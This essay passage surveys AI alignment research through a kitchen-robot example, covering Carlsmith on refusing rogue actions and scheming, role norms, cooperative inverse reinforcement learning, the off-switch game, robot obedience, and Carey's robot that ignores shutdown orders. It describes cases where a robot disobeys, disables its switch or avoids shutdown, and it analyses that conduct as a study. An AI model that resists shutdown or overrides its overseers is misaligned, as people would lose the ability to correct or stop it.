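### Safe motives built from unfamiliar concepts

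Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives a machine a mix of strange drives that happen to earn reward, and that a powerful machine would reshape the world to suit those drives, leaving nothing that people care about. Joe Carlsmith answers them in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He accepts that a machine's long-term goals would have to be exactly right if it pursued them without limit. But he thinks developers should aim for a machine that follows instructions and refuses to take rogue actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

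Carlsmith contrasts recognising a cat in an unusual photograph with producing the most catlike image possible. A system with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can usually do the first. Image classifiers do, although some doctored pictures fool them and not people. The second task is riskier because the system searches for the image that scores highest, and if its concept is wrong, that image may be very strange. Carlsmith thinks refusing rogue actions is more like recognition. Suppose one system cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second system is harder to predict, but it is a danger only if it goes wrong in a case where lying would gain it power.

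By human-like motives, Carlsmith means motives made from human concepts. A machine that wanted nothing but paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have human-like motives in this sense. His argument has several conditions:

- The system is not scheming, which means behaving well in training so that it can gain power later.
- Its good behaviour carries over from situations where it could do little damage to the first ones where it could do a lot.
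- It has few opportunities to go rogue. If it had many, it might obey a rule against lying and find a route to power that involved no lies.
- Its aversion to rogue actions outweighs the goals people give it, such as making money over ten years, without making it too cautious to be useful.

Carlsmith hopes that systems of intermediate ability can meet these conditions, since the good behaviour of existing systems has carried over fairly well to new situations. This evidence is weaker for the second condition, because few of those situations gave a system a real chance to seize power. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in machines smarter than people.

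A system can refuse to seize power without a source model of widowhood. However, throwing away a chipped cup is not a rogue action, so a robot that met all of Carlsmith's conditions might still do it when told to tidy up. Carlsmith assumes that an instruction-following system will interpret instructions much as people do, which requires at least an implicit model of what people mean. His argument therefore suggests that preventing a catastrophe may take much less knowledge of human values than looking after one person well.

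### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to preferences as a target for machines. They share Sotala's complaint that preferences without reasons are a poor guide to new situations. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, using thick concepts such as health and helpfulness. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Like Chang, they hold that there may be no rate of exchange between some of these standards, although a single reward function would have to supply one.

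Knowing the old woman's reasons would still not settle what a machine should do when her wishes conflict, change or harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a system should follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. People who disagree about how to live may still agree on how a home help should behave. The old woman, her daughter and a care agency might agree, for example, that the kitchen robot must ask before throwing away belongings, keep conversations private and call a nurse after a fall. The agreement may be unfair, though, if the old woman depends on her daughter and is afraid to object.

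The rule about belongings protects the cup even if the robot knows nothing about grief. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the other person's goals, and they call for richer models of human motivation that include people's reasons. A robot that follows a norm of helpfulness therefore still needs a model of the old woman, though the norm limits what it may do with that model.

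### A game in which only the person knows the reward

Designers could write a norm requiring a robot to ask when it is unsure. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game that gives the robot its own reason to find out what a person wants. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only she knows it, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her some rather than coming to want coffee itself.

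The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items of office stationery while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Making two paperclips would give her the most at first, 1.02. But a robot that started with no opinion would then estimate that a paperclip is worth 0.75 to her and make 90 of them, which are worth only 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 at first, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not allow for this kind of teaching because it assumes that she acts as if no robot were there.

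*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) adds a psychological model of teaching to the game. The person still chooses by the exponential formula, but the value of each action includes its effect on what the robot believes. In a simulated kitchen, the person wants soup while the robot thinks she wants salad, and she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to teach infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it helps with the soup. A robot that assumes she is ignoring its beliefs never learns what she wants.

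With four possible recipes, the pair made the right meal this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | She ignores what the robot believes, and it assumes so | She teaches, and the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot assumed, so these figures show how much a correct model helps, not how well this model describes real cooks. Fisac and colleagues also note that a signal can have more than one workable meaning. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", provided that the person and the robot expect the same meaning. People would settle on the obvious pairing, so the robot has to know what seems obvious to people. It needs an error model and the part of an attention model that covers what the cook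 thinks the robot believes, but it does not need to know why she wants soup.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the kitchen robot is considering clearing out the back of the cupboard. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 to the old woman and a 20% chance that it is worth −30 to her, because something there is precious. If she always decides correctly, the options compare as follows.

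| What the robot does | Average value to her |
|---|---|
| Clears the cupboard at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes it and waits | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

The robot gains 6 by waiting, because she will switch it off only when the clear-out would hurt her. It doesn't need to know what is precious or why. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never the worse choice if the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

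The gain from waiting depends on how the robot thinks she decides. If it expects her to make the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below about 43%. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it puts the chance that the clear-out is good at 95%, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 11e, so it will act without her if it expects her to be wrong more than about 14% of the time. If it is certain that it is right, it has a reason to wait only if it expects her never to be wrong.

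Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that wrongly thinks an old woman is as unreliable as a toddler will not defer to her either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where a person first communicates her preferences to the robot. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about what she wants. Designers cannot just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot with another way of learning what a person wants might disable its switch before finding out.

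She may also approve the clear-out because she has forgotten what is in the cupboard. Suppose that when something precious is there, she remembers it only half the time. Waiting is then worth 8 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 5. This is still better than acting at once, but the robot could raise it to 8 by showing her the contents before she decides. The robot needs a model of attention to choose to do this, but a very simple one is enough, such as the rule that people forget what is at the back of their cupboards.

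### Obedience with the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what a person wants and then does what seems best for her. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot with the right model of her does better by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the greater this advantage eventually becomes, although the robot also learns more slowly.

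A robot whose model of the old woman's values leaves out something she cares about may do worse than one that simply obeys. Suppose the kitchen robot's model includes only the number of things in the cupboard, and she tells it to throw out nine of the ten and keep the cup. Throwing out all ten would be better if she liked empty cupboards, and throwing out none would be better if she liked full ones. Her order is never the best option under this model, so a robot acting on the model will never follow it, however often she repeats it.

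In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed too little, while robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest that the robot obey every order for a trial period, while checking how often its model would have led it to refuse a first order. If that happens often, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. As before, a wrong value of β made no difference to a robot that picked the reward function that best fitted the human's orders. So here a designer may gain more from a source model, which would suggest features such as who once owned a cup, than from a more exact error model.

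In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot that can do a safe job worth 1, or a risky job that is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its program where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the bad outcome is worth 54. This faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky job in either case. Nothing the person says could change its decision, so it has no reason to obey an order to shut down. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average value by 2.5, more than all the other cases can make up.

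The theorems about deferring assume a robot's probabilities for the reward functions are correct, so they do not cover this robot. Programming it to obey every shutdown order makes the game worth playing again, because the person can ask for the safe job and stop the robot if it starts the risky one. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the point at which she could stop it, the losses return. Giving it a large reward for shutting down would not solve the problem either, because even a robot without the fault would then shut itself down and do no work. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on a correct model of everything a person might want.

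### How much a norm requires

Defenders of role norms can reply that applying a norm takes far less than a complete theory of what people value. A pharmacist can check doses, refuse forged prescriptions and keep customers' illnesses private without knowing what matters most to them. Likewise, the rule about belongings protects the cup, the husband's reading glasses and anything else in the house.

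It would also make the robot ask about every dead battery. The designers might add an exception for rubbish, and the robot would then have to judge, though not precisely, whether a chipped cup is rubbish. Suppose that each question does the old woman 0.1 units of harm by annoying her, and that losing something precious does her 100. The robot should ask whenever the chance that a thing is precious is above 1 in 1,000. It might guess that one old cup in 50 is precious to its owner and one dead battery in a million. It would then ask about the cup and not the battery, even if both guesses were wrong by a factor of ten. The robot needs only a fragment of a source model for this, that people grow attached to old things, and the old woman can supply the rest by answering its questions.

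A norm such as "do not harm" is harder to apply. Suppose the daughter tells the robot that she is seriously ill and asks it to keep this from her mother, who then asks why her daughter sounds so tired. Telling the mother would break a confidence, while lying might spare her some worry but deprive her of the chance to help. People who accept the norm could disagree about which would do more harm. The people who negotiate the robot's role could settle this case by agreeing that it never lies and leaves family news to the family. But that rule would not help in a case they had not foreseen, and the robot would have to work out what the norm is meant to prevent. McDowell raised this difficulty about the word "cruel".

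Requests need interpreting too. If the old woman says "Get rid of everything in there that we don't use", her words include the cup, but she may have been thinking only of the jam jars. The robot needs a model of her attention to suspect this, and could confirm it by asking her one question.

The reply is therefore strong only when someone can answer the robot's questions. Suppose the old woman loses her memory and has to move into a care home, where she has room for ten of her possessions. She can no longer say which ones matter to her, and her daughter never knew about the cup. A norm can require the robot to pack what she would have wanted, but the robot would have to know what the cup meant to her, perhaps from her old letters, to choose it.
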